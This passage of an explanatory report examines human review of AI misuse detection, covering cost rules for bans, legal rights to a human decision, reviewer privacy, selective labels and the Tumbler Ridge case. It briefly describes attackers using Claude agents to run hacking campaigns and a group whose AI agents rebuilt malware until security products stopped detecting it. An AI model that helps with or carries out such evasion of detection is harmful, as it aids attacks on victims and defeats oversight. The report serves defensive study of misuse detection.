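| Probability of misuse | Ignore | Ban | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 2.2 | Ignore |
| 1% | 10.0 | 19.8 | 4.0 | Review |
| 5% | 50.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 | Review |
| 20% | 200.0 | 16.0 | 41.8 | Ban |

Review is the cheapest option when the probability of misuse, p, is between about 0.25% and 8.2%. Below that range, ignoring the case costs less (1000p, compared with 2 + 199p for review), and above it, a ban costs less. If the analyst misses 50% of misuse instead of 20%, the cost of review rises to 2 + 499p and the range shrinks to between about 0.4% and 3.5%. A company with less accurate analysts should therefore send them fewer cases.

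Review can be worthwhile for some range of cases even if the analysts aren't very good. With these costs, that range disappears only when an analyst's miss rate and wrongful-ban rate add up to about 95%, and deciding by coin toss would give 100%. Analysts also don't have to be better than the detector overall, as long as they can tell good users from bad ones in the cases that are hard for the detector.

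The upper limit may look shocking because, at a 10% probability of misuse, the rule recommends a ban without review even though nine out of ten of the people affected would be harmless. This follows from treating a wrongful ban as only a fiftieth as bad as a miss. If a wrongful ban is assigned a cost of 200, review has the lowest expected cost from about 1.4% to 48%. In the earlier two-detector example, 15% of the cases left in the queue were real misuse. A case with that probability would be banned automatically under the first set of costs and sent to a reviewer under the second. A company that dislikes the first result should assign a higher cost to wrongful bans, and using the rule requires stating that cost explicitly.

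The rule works only if the detector's score is a true probability, so that about 5% of the cases scored at 5% are misuse. Raw scores often don't meet this condition. The rule also requires the analyst's error rate to be the same at every score, but the fact-checkers tried less hard when the model seemed sure, and people tend to miss targets that rarely appear. Finally, the same disguise may fool both the detector and the analyst. If so, the analyst's miss rate will be highest in the cases where a second look matters most.

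### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Adding a human reviewer can make things worse, even if the reviewer does no harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they often can't. Officials can then use the promise of oversight to justify an algorithm they should have fixed or rejected. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

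US immigration officers, for example, used a risk tool that recommended whether to detain or release people, and they could override it. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, and two levels of human review did little to counteract the change. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override recommendations to detain, even though these were now much more common, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

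Green has made a similar point about human review of Gmail account bans, saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). If a company banned users at Anthropic's rate of about 63,000 a day and assigned 100 people to approve the bans in eight-hour shifts, it could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every ban, but each review would last only about 45 seconds.

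The reviewer may also get the blame when something goes wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. For example, it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for a wrongful ban if they saw only the flagged sentence and had 45 seconds to read it.

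Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept much of this criticism, including that policymakers too often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering the new problems this creates. But their conclusion is more hopeful. They want regulators to decide what the person is there to do and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. Price later told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking whether it is accurate are different jobs. A doctor needs time and training to check accuracy, and the hospital needs to monitor how well the doctor and the AI perform together.

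The hotline workers in Allegheny County had a role that was close to well designed, because they had evidence that the tool did not use, access to the original records and the authority to disagree. An AI company could give its reviewers the same things, and could ask them a specific question, such as whether a customer really is a security firm, instead of whether the flag "looks right". It could also hide the detector's score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, which should make the reviewer less likely to count the same evidence twice. But the company can't answer Green's criticism unless it knows how often its reviewers reject a flag and how often they are right to do so.

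## The case for a human decision as a matter of right

The evidence so far compares how many mistakes analysts and detectors make, and how serious those mistakes are. But some people think a company that accuses someone of misuse owes them a decision by a person, even if a machine would be right more often. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called Sunny wrote that OpenAI had closed their account, rejected their appeal and refused to consider another. Sunny asked only that a person at OpenAI review the case once more. Outsiders can't check the story, and a guilty user could have written the same post, but even a guilty user might reasonably want to know that a person had reviewed the case.

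### What a person is supposed to add

Defenders of a right to a human decision want someone to hear the accused user's reasons, answer for the outcome and correct any mistake. One purpose of hearing the user is accuracy, since they may know something that isn't in the conversation, such as who employs them. But a language model can also read an explanation and reply to it, so the case for this right has to rest on something that only a person can provide.

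In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Unlike an automated detector, a human moderator could also lose an account or be visited by the police. The argument is strong for criminal trials but seems weaker for decisions about chatbot subscriptions.

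It is also unclear how accountable an anonymous moderator is. The company is responsible for a ban whether a person or a machine decided on it, and the user will probably never learn the moderator's name. Requiring the company to give reasons and reverse its mistakes may do more for accountability than requiring a human to make the decision.

Another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" might be better than a right to a human one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 innocent users appeal their bans, and that a machine would wrongly uphold 30 of the bans while human reviewers would uphold 50. A right to human review, which is meant to protect these users, would then leave 20 more of them banned.

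A company can avoid this by letting the reviewer lift bans that the machine has upheld but not restore bans that it has lifted. No more than 30 innocent users will then stay banned, but some guilty users will persuade the reviewer to let them back in. That may be acceptable for users who sent petty spam, but not for those who sought help with a weapon.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data protection authorities count the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, so closing a paid account probably qualifies, though blocking a single reply probably doesn't.

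The article allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if another law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An AI company could therefore argue that it must automate bans to run its service, but it would still need to provide human intervention when a banned user asked for it.

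In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the existing approach of a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments have since resisted the change. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 draft of their first compromise text did not include it. The existing article applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

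The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, has a more specific rule for complaints. Article 20(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids leaving those decisions entirely to software. The rule covers complaints about suspended accounts, but it doesn't stop software from imposing the suspension. The word "supervision" also allows software to do much of the complaint review.

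Only some parts of an AI service count as an online platform, because a platform must make users' material available to the public. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that this definition covers public custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and share with others. The definition does not cover private prompts. A user banned for publishing a fraudulent GPT could therefore invoke Article 20(6), while a user banned for planning the same fraud in a private chat probably could not. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the DSA.

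On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this will require OpenAI to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data from January 2027. The designation doesn't extend Article 20 to private chats, because that article binds online platforms, not search engines.

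Article 12 is broader but weaker. It requires every intermediary service to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* sets out. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an AI chat interface as the contact point for European users and also lists a phone number. Article 12 doesn't entitle a caller to have the person who answers the phone decide the case, even if a person does answer.

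### When a person opens the file

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22 for private companies, but it has special rules on child sexual abuse material. A company that learns of apparent such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. The law does not require companies to search for such material or to have a person view a file before reporting it.

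Whether a person viewed a file before it was reported can matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that Google staff had previously classified as abuse. Google reported the attachments without any employee opening them, and an investigator then opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this was an unlawful search and threw out Wilson's conviction.

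The government may usually repeat a search that a private party has already made, because it learns nothing new by doing so. The *Wilson* court held that the investigator had gone further than Google, since Google's software had only compared fingerprints and the investigator saw the pictures. Had a Google employee opened the files first, the investigator would probably not have needed a warrant. Two other federal appeals courts had accepted searches based on hash matches, in 2018 and 2020. Another agreed with *Wilson* in 2024 that such a search needs a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

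*Wilson* is a poor argument for a right to human review by the company. It protects suspects by requiring the police to get a warrant, and a moderator who opens the file can remove that protection. But the moderator may also prevent a false accusation, particularly when a classifier has flagged a new image that is not on any list. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI said it temporarily removed images that its classifiers had flagged and had a human moderator check them before it reported them.

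A human reviewer can judge a case without hearing from the accused. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 on a father who had photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs, a human moderator would have checked them, and Google closed the father's account. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hearing the father's explanation would have helped more than checking the photographs again.

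These reports are few enough for people to examine carefully. OpenAI's total was 126,597 in the first half of 2026, up from 107,817 in the previous half-year, a figure quoted by No AI Lockout, a website that tracks account bans. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 2026 reports would take about 21,000 hours, the work of roughly 20 full-time staff for six months. Staff would also have to review the false alarms that never became reports, and the work is distressing. At Anthropic, a classifier for new images produced 2,018 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 11 a day, and another 193 reports concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking.

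### What happens on appeal

According to OpenAI, human agents typically decided in 2024 whether a user had broken a rule. Software then counted the breaches, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated breaches. This reverses the usual division of labour. It is close to the recommendation of Meehl's successors that people supply the observations and a rule combine them. OpenAI also said that a human agent reviewed appeals against account closures.

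OpenAI's more recent promises are vaguer. By May 2026, it was telling users that it "may" notify them of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision when they appeal, without specifying that a person would do the reassessing. OpenAI may still have a person review every appeal, but a banned user could not use that wording to require it.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains why its European enforcement counts are a poor guide to how many people it has banned. OpenAI counts each action separately, even when several result from the same piece of content, and it classes warnings as suspensions. It publishes its counts of automated actions and appeals in spreadsheets that cover only EU users, and its main transparency page has no worldwide total for bans or appeals.

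Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts worldwide in the first half of 2025. It received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or 2.9% of those appealed. A year later, it was banning more than 16 times as many accounts and reversed about 10.6% of appealed bans. The European Commission reports that social media companies and other online platforms have overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally since the DSA began to apply. Many of those decisions concerned a single post rather than a whole account, so the difference in rates doesn't prove that Anthropic is more accurate or less willing to admit mistakes.

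When a person reverses a detector's verdict on appeal, they may have an explanation from the user that the detector never received. The detector might also have changed its verdict if it had received that explanation, so the reversal doesn't prove that a person is a better judge. If only accuracy matters, this is a reason to let users explain themselves, whether a person or a detector reviews the explanation.

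Whoever reviews an appeal also needs the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews disputes between users and platforms, may decide for the user by default if the platform does not send it the disputed content within 30 days (*Transparency Report*, 2026). An AI company could adopt the same rule internally, so that a ban lapses if staff can't produce the conversation that justified it.

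### Strangers reading private conversations

A right to human review can conflict with the right to privacy, because the reviewer has to read what the user wrote. In the earlier example with invented numbers, analysts who read every flag would see about 105 harmless conversations for each real case of misuse, and still five or six with a second detector. Most users whose harmless conversations were read would probably have preferred that nobody read them, and they would never know that a person had cleared them.

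Many users seem not to expect human readers. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The suit will represent other users only if a court approves it as a class action.

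The same month, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported a practice similar to the one in the complaint. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies, for example to make later replies less flattering. The contractors were improving the product, not looking for misuse. They did not see usernames, and OpenAI tried to remove personal details first, but it acknowledged that some could get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes indicated where the person might live.

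A company can improve its model with conversations from volunteers, and Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review for this purpose only when users have opted in. But companies can't let users opt out of misuse review, because fraudsters would do so. Misuse reviewers also need to be able to link a conversation to an account, while people rating replies don't need to know whose they are. Misuse review therefore has a stronger justification but is more intrusive. OpenAI says that it limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

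Users can't weigh any of this unless companies tell them. As Constantin reports, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, whether or not the eventual reader could identify them. When reporters asked OpenAI where it had told users about Project Lily's readers, it did not answer, and it later pointed to a help page.

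### Every ban, or only some?

A right to a human decision on every ban would be expensive and intrusive, and many users would gain little from it. A spammer with 500 accounts created automatically has no obvious claim to 500 hearings. Human review on appeal protects privacy better, because the user has asked for somebody to read the case. It also gives reviewers more time. A team of 100 people would have about 22 minutes for each appeal at Anthropic, compared with 45 seconds for each ban if they reviewed them all.

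Appeals help only the people who make them, and few of Anthropic's banned users appealed. Some of those who didn't were surely guilty, but an innocent user might not know how to appeal or might expect to be refused. A company that relies on appeals should therefore tell banned users what they are accused of and how to reply, and ideally promise that a person will read the reply.

An appeal is also no use if the harm is done before anyone hears it. A company can restore an account the next day, but it can't undo a visit by armed police, so the case for having a person decide first is much stronger for referrals to the police. Bans that cut people off from their work are in between. A company could suspend those accounts at once, invite an explanation, and have a person decide whether to make the ban permanent.

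A human review that lasts only seconds probably doesn't satisfy the right in law or in spirit. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not interviewed the drivers before closing their accounts.

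## Whether analysts can learn from misuse cases

A right to a human decision is more useful when the person deciding can tell misuse from innocent activity. According to Kahneman and Klein, acquiring this kind of skill requires reliable signs and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Analysts at the same AI company may have both of these in some review queues and neither in others.

### Six kinds of misuse

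AI companies don't publish how many confirmed misuse cases their analysts see or how long analysts wait to learn whether a case was really misuse, so the entries below are rough estimates based on what the companies have disclosed.

| Kind of misuse | How reliable the signs are | When the truth comes out | Confirmed cases an analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Very reliable, because the file matches one on a list | At once | Many, though software does the matching |
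| Scams | Good across a network of accounts, poor in a single chat | Days to months, if victims complain | Potentially many |
| Hacking | Fair but changing, and security testers make similar requests | Hours to months, if a victim finds the break-in | Some |
| Influence campaigns | Fair for spotting coordination, weaker for finding the client | Weeks to months, often through outside researchers | Few |
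| Dangerous biology | Weak, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons | Often never | Very few |
| Planned violence | Weak, because many people make threats they won't carry out | Soon if there is an attack, otherwise often never | Very few |

Known abuse images come closest to meeting both conditions, but analysts have little to learn from them. Scams need more interpretation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps. The studio's instructions looked like an ordinary role-play request, and no single exchange revealed the deception. An analyst who can see the whole network has much better signs of the deception, and cheated customers can eventually confirm it.

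Anthropic may notice an influence campaign while its organisers are still planning it, but it cannot see what happens once the content leaves Claude. Its investigators then need public research and data from other platforms to find out whether they were right.

In biology, analysts may never find out whether a case was misuse. Research on how a virus evades the immune system can help people weaken the virus or make it more dangerous, and even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An analyst could study all 35 and still not know whether any was part of a weapons programme.

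Planned violence poses a similar problem, since even an arrest after a referral doesn't prove that the user would have attacked anyone.

### Signs that stop working

Hacking offers better signs, but they are changing quickly. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that for decades, investigators attributed sophisticated attacks to states and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage group had each used Claude to attack many victims, which would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier.

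The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a much weaker sign of skill than it once was, because Claude can carry out techniques that the user doesn't understand. In Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, the median account used 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have pointed to a well-funded and experienced group. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. The choice of product didn't help identify riskier users either. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but people who used only the chat window had similar risk scores.

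Anthropic now pays more attention to the stage of the attack at which someone uses Claude. Two-thirds of the 832 accounts used it to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network they have already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all 832. However, lateral movement is among the activities that Anthropic's scoring weights most heavily, so accounts that used it would tend to score higher whether or not they did more damage.

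The stage of an attack is also becoming a less useful sign of how dangerous the attacker is. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this. If ordinary attackers keep moving into the later stages, analysts will no longer be able to use those stages to identify the dangerous ones.

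In June 2026, Anthropic expected scaffolding to be a more lasting sign. Scaffolding is the software that attackers build around a model so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. By September, Anthropic was reporting that publicly available tools reproduced much of it. It now considers intent the main difference between states and smaller groups. Investigators can sometimes infer intent from what attackers steal and what they do with it. For example, an extortion gang threatens to publish customer records, while a spy is more likely to copy drone designs quietly. But this evidence often appears only after the theft. Anthropic also warns that in biology, open malice often suggests that a user is not very sophisticated, since more capable people hide it.

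Some attackers also change their methods on purpose. The Russian espionage group in the September report had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuild it until it went undetected. Shanteau's successful experts, such as soil judges, mostly worked with material that stayed the same while they examined it. An analyst who needs months of cases to learn a sign of misuse gets little use from one that disappears in weeks, and may keep trusting it afterwards.

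### Many alarms and few attacks

Corporate security teams have done similar work for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have measured some of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received an average of about 134,000 alerts a day at first and 25,000 a day later on. These were the causes of the later alerts:

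| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Real security events with an acceptable explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Security staff call the third kind of alert a "benign trigger". The alert is technically correct, but somebody who knows the organisation can see that nothing is wrong, as when a security firm asks Claude for malware. Software blocked about 45% of the later alerts without human help. That still left nearly 13,800 a day, or about 1,500 for each member of the team.

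The team confirmed only 11 successful attacks in those four years, so an analyst there could handle alerts for a year and see only two or three real break-ins. Four of the 11 could not have been detected from the network alerts. Over a longer period, the team discovered two-thirds of successful attacks on the day they began, but fuller feedback was slow because finding out what had happened took an average of 53 days. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and a bank or an AI company could have very different figures.

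When real misuse is rare, analysts learn less and their morale suffers. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained two groups to judge simulated security alarms. Real alarms made up 52% of one group's training set and 12% of the other's. When both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, the group trained with more real alarms caught more of the attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A company can make misuse more common in training than it is in real traffic, and it can plant cases with known answers in the queue.

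In another experiment in the same paper, knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. An analyst who moves to an AI company from a bank or the police may therefore need time to learn what ordinary chatbot use looks like.

Analysts can also make the right decision without knowing why it was right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six real cases from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the cases correctly.

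The 83% is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six alarms seem to have had harmless causes, such as a scheduled scan or an unstable WiFi connection. Calling every alarm false would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The low figure for explanations is harder to interpret. The neonatal nurses recognised infections without being able to name the signs, whereas these analysts did give explanations, most of them wrong or imprecise. An analyst who clears an alarm for the wrong reason can easily apply that reason to the next case, and may then make a mistake. With 12 people and six cases, the study can't show how common this is.

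### The accounts nobody examines

Analysts learn mostly from the cases that detectors flag, so they rarely find out whether the other cases were misuse. This is known as the selective labels problem. It also occurs in bail decisions, where no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 accounts are misusing a company's model. Detectors flag 600 of them, along with many harmless accounts. Analysts ban 700 of the flagged accounts, and 550 of those bans are right. Their precision is 550 ÷ 700, or 79%, but their recall is 550 ÷ 1,000, or 55%. Of the 450 misusing accounts they failed to ban, they wrongly cleared 50 and never saw the other 400, so they can't learn from those 400.

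Even the 79% figure assumes that somebody tells the analysts which bans were wrong. If they rely on appeals, and users appeal at Anthropic's rate of about 3.5 per 100 bans, 700 bans will bring about 25 appeals. If all 25 succeed, the other 675 bans will still look correct. The analysts could then believe they were right 96% of the time, although 150 of the people they banned were innocent.

The missing accounts also give analysts a distorted idea of what misuse looks like. If the detector looks for certain hacking jargon, for example, that jargon might appear in 540 of the 600 abusive accounts it flags but only 40 of the 400 it misses. Analysts would then see the jargon in 90% of abusive accounts, when the true share is 58%. Reviewing more cases from the same queue would make them more confident in the 90% figure.

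*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem as probabilities. A company wants to know P(misuse | signs), the probability that an account with certain signs is misusing the model. Its records give P(misuse | signs, suspicion), the probability of misuse among accounts that have those signs and that someone already suspected. The two probabilities can differ greatly when suspicion depends on something other than the recorded signs.

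Misuse cases are often hard to learn from because the person who made the decision may have known things that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also raises this difficulty. For example, an investigator might ban an account after a phone call from another company. Anyone who later studied only the conversations could wrongly attribute the ban to a harmless phrase.

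Angelova and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict bail judges. An AI company that assigned cases to its reviewers at random could use the same method to estimate how many abusers they wrongly clear. But the method wouldn't help with the 400 accounts in the example, because even the strictest reviewer never sees them.

The study of 832 accounts has the same gap, because it covers only banned users Anthropic had enough detail about. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), more sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude and use models that nobody monitors. So the study is good evidence about the hackers Anthropic catches but much weaker evidence about the most capable ones.

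A mistaken ban can also look like a success. If a company bans a harmless user who appeared to be planning an attack, no attack follows, and the ban seems to have prevented one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that people see only what happens after the decision they made, not what would have happened after the other one, and that the decision itself can change the outcome. Hogarth's typhoid doctor worked in this kind of wicked environment, because he spread the disease he predicted.

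A user's response to a ban may not show whether the ban was correct. A banned user who opens another account looks like a determined fraudster, but a freelancer who needs Claude for work might do the same. Not appealing can look like an admission of guilt. An analyst who wants to find fault with the user can read almost any reaction as a sign of guilt.

### Who confirms a lead

Software flags unusual transactions, and bank staff decide which ones might involve money laundering. The staff get plenty of practice at this but very little feedback. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) calls reducing false positives a key challenge. If a transaction still looks suspicious after review, an American bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, an office of the US Treasury. Banks and other businesses filed over 4.1 million of these reports in 2025, about 8% more than the year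 before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

The banks seldom learn whether a report was useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found that FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback because law enforcement agencies mostly didn't collect the information it needed, as ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports. FinCEN does survey those agencies, but GAO later found that few responded and that the results might be unreliable.

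One attempt to improve this is Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats, a partnership with financial institutions that American tax investigators announced in March 2025. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* shows that these investigators value what banks send them, but not that most reports are useful. If 1,000 investigations each drew on ten reports, they would use 10,000 of the 4.1 million. A bank employee could file reports for years without hearing about one that was useful.

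An AI company's reviewers could end up in the same position, especially if they never learn the outcome of the cases they escalate. Its investigators have better opportunities to learn, because they can check a lead with people who have separate evidence. A victim can confirm that the records an attacker described are missing. Another company may find the same person behind accounts on its own service. If the police seize a server, its login and payment records can show whether the accounts an investigator linked belonged to one group.

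Anthropic describes several checks of this kind. It began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers, whose reporting independently confirmed who was involved. In an investigation of data theft and extortion, Anthropic worked with victims, industry partners and government authorities. It also found that its identification of the Russian espionage group agreed with public reporting. That agreement is weaker evidence if the investigators had read the reporting first, because the reporting may have influenced their conclusion.

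Outside confirmation is also selective, because investigators pursue the leads they consider most important, and a victim who has lost data is more likely to reply than a company that has noticed nothing. The outcomes analysts learn this way are still far more informative than the absence of an appeal. An AI company could make better use of them by recording what each outside party found, including when a lead turned out to be wrong, and telling the reviewer who first escalated the case.

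### How the gaps reach the detectors

Detectors trained on analysts' decisions inherit these problems. In the earlier example, the training data would include 150 innocent accounts labelled "misuse". If the company also labelled every account it had not banned "harmless", 450 abusers would get that label. The classifier could then match the analysts' decisions almost perfectly in tests and still miss the same abusers.

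Researchers on financial crime have described both kinds of error. *AMLgentex* (2025) warns that a bank's internal labels don't always represent confirmed money laundering. Staff may report a transaction out of caution, monitoring may miss laundering, or an investigator may wrongly close a case. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), which uses machine learning to look for money laundering in insurance claims, relies on labels that depend on a series of human decisions. Only some fraud investigations led to a laundering investigation, and a claim was labeled "laundering" if the insurer still suspected it afterwards and reported it. A model trained on such labels can learn which claims an investigator would find suspicious, but not necessarily which customers are criminals.

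The 2018 paper on expert consistency suggests a partial remedy. The model learns from experts' judgment on the kinds of cases they consistently dismiss, and from observed outcomes on the rest. This is sensible if the experts have good reason to be confident, but the model would learn to dismiss a new scam if every reviewer mistakenly considered it harmless.

Analysts also affect detectors more directly, by specifying what to ignore. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of rules for detecting hacking. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, for example to stop a trusted program from triggering alerts. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% were still in force three years later. The counts are approximate because about 17% of the exclusions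 the method identified in a hand-checked sample were not real.

An old exclusion may still be a good one, and each probably spared someone many useless alerts. But an attacker with no special privileges could meet 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing the right file name. Exclusions also lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique, so the maintainers did not seem to prioritize the most dangerous gaps.

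Once an exclusion is in place, analysts stop seeing the cases it covers, so they lose the evidence they would need to recognize that it was a mistake. An AI company that lets reviewers silence a noisy detector could give every exclusion an expiry date and examine a random sample of the excluded cases before renewing it.

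## Deciding when to tell the police

Analysts have few cases of planned violence to learn from, and their mistakes in these cases can lead to deaths. The best-known example is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's detector had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account and its staff had examined it, so they had a chance to act.

### What happened at OpenAI

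OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed the outline of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users who return had missed.

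The public knows about the company's internal argument mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises. About a dozen employees discussed the user's posts, which had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman later said the activity did not meet the company's bar of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

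According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), the employees who wanted to report the account saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". If that is accurate, they and their managers used almost the same test and reached opposite conclusions. O'Leary's phrase is narrower than both versions of the test, since a person can pose a risk without discussing a plan. The two sides may have disagreed as much about what the rule required as about the risk the user posed.

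Lawsuits make more serious claims. One, filed in March 2026 on behalf of a girl the attacker shot three times, alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, including the choice of weapons. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that victims' families filed seven suits in April and that surviving students and teachers later filed 30 more. The new suits accuse OpenAI of "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police. These are allegations, and as of late April 2026 nobody had published the conversations, so outsiders could not check the claims or judge whether the managers had applied the threshold correctly.

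### Which part failed

The detector worked on the first account, but The Next Web overlooks the second account when it concludes that the failure came entirely after detection. After a ban, a company can't see what a user is doing unless it recognises them when they come back. OpenAI gave up its ability to monitor a worrying user without telling anyone else what it knew.

Investigators are better placed than reviewers to find a returning user, but OpenAI had set up its investigations team for other work. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

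Some of the analysts seem to have judged the user correctly, but one correct warning is weak evidence of skill. If the same analysts had also urged managers to report 500 other users that year, none of whom hurt anyone, the managers would have had some reason to discount the next warning. OpenAI has not said how many accounts its staff wanted to report in 2025.

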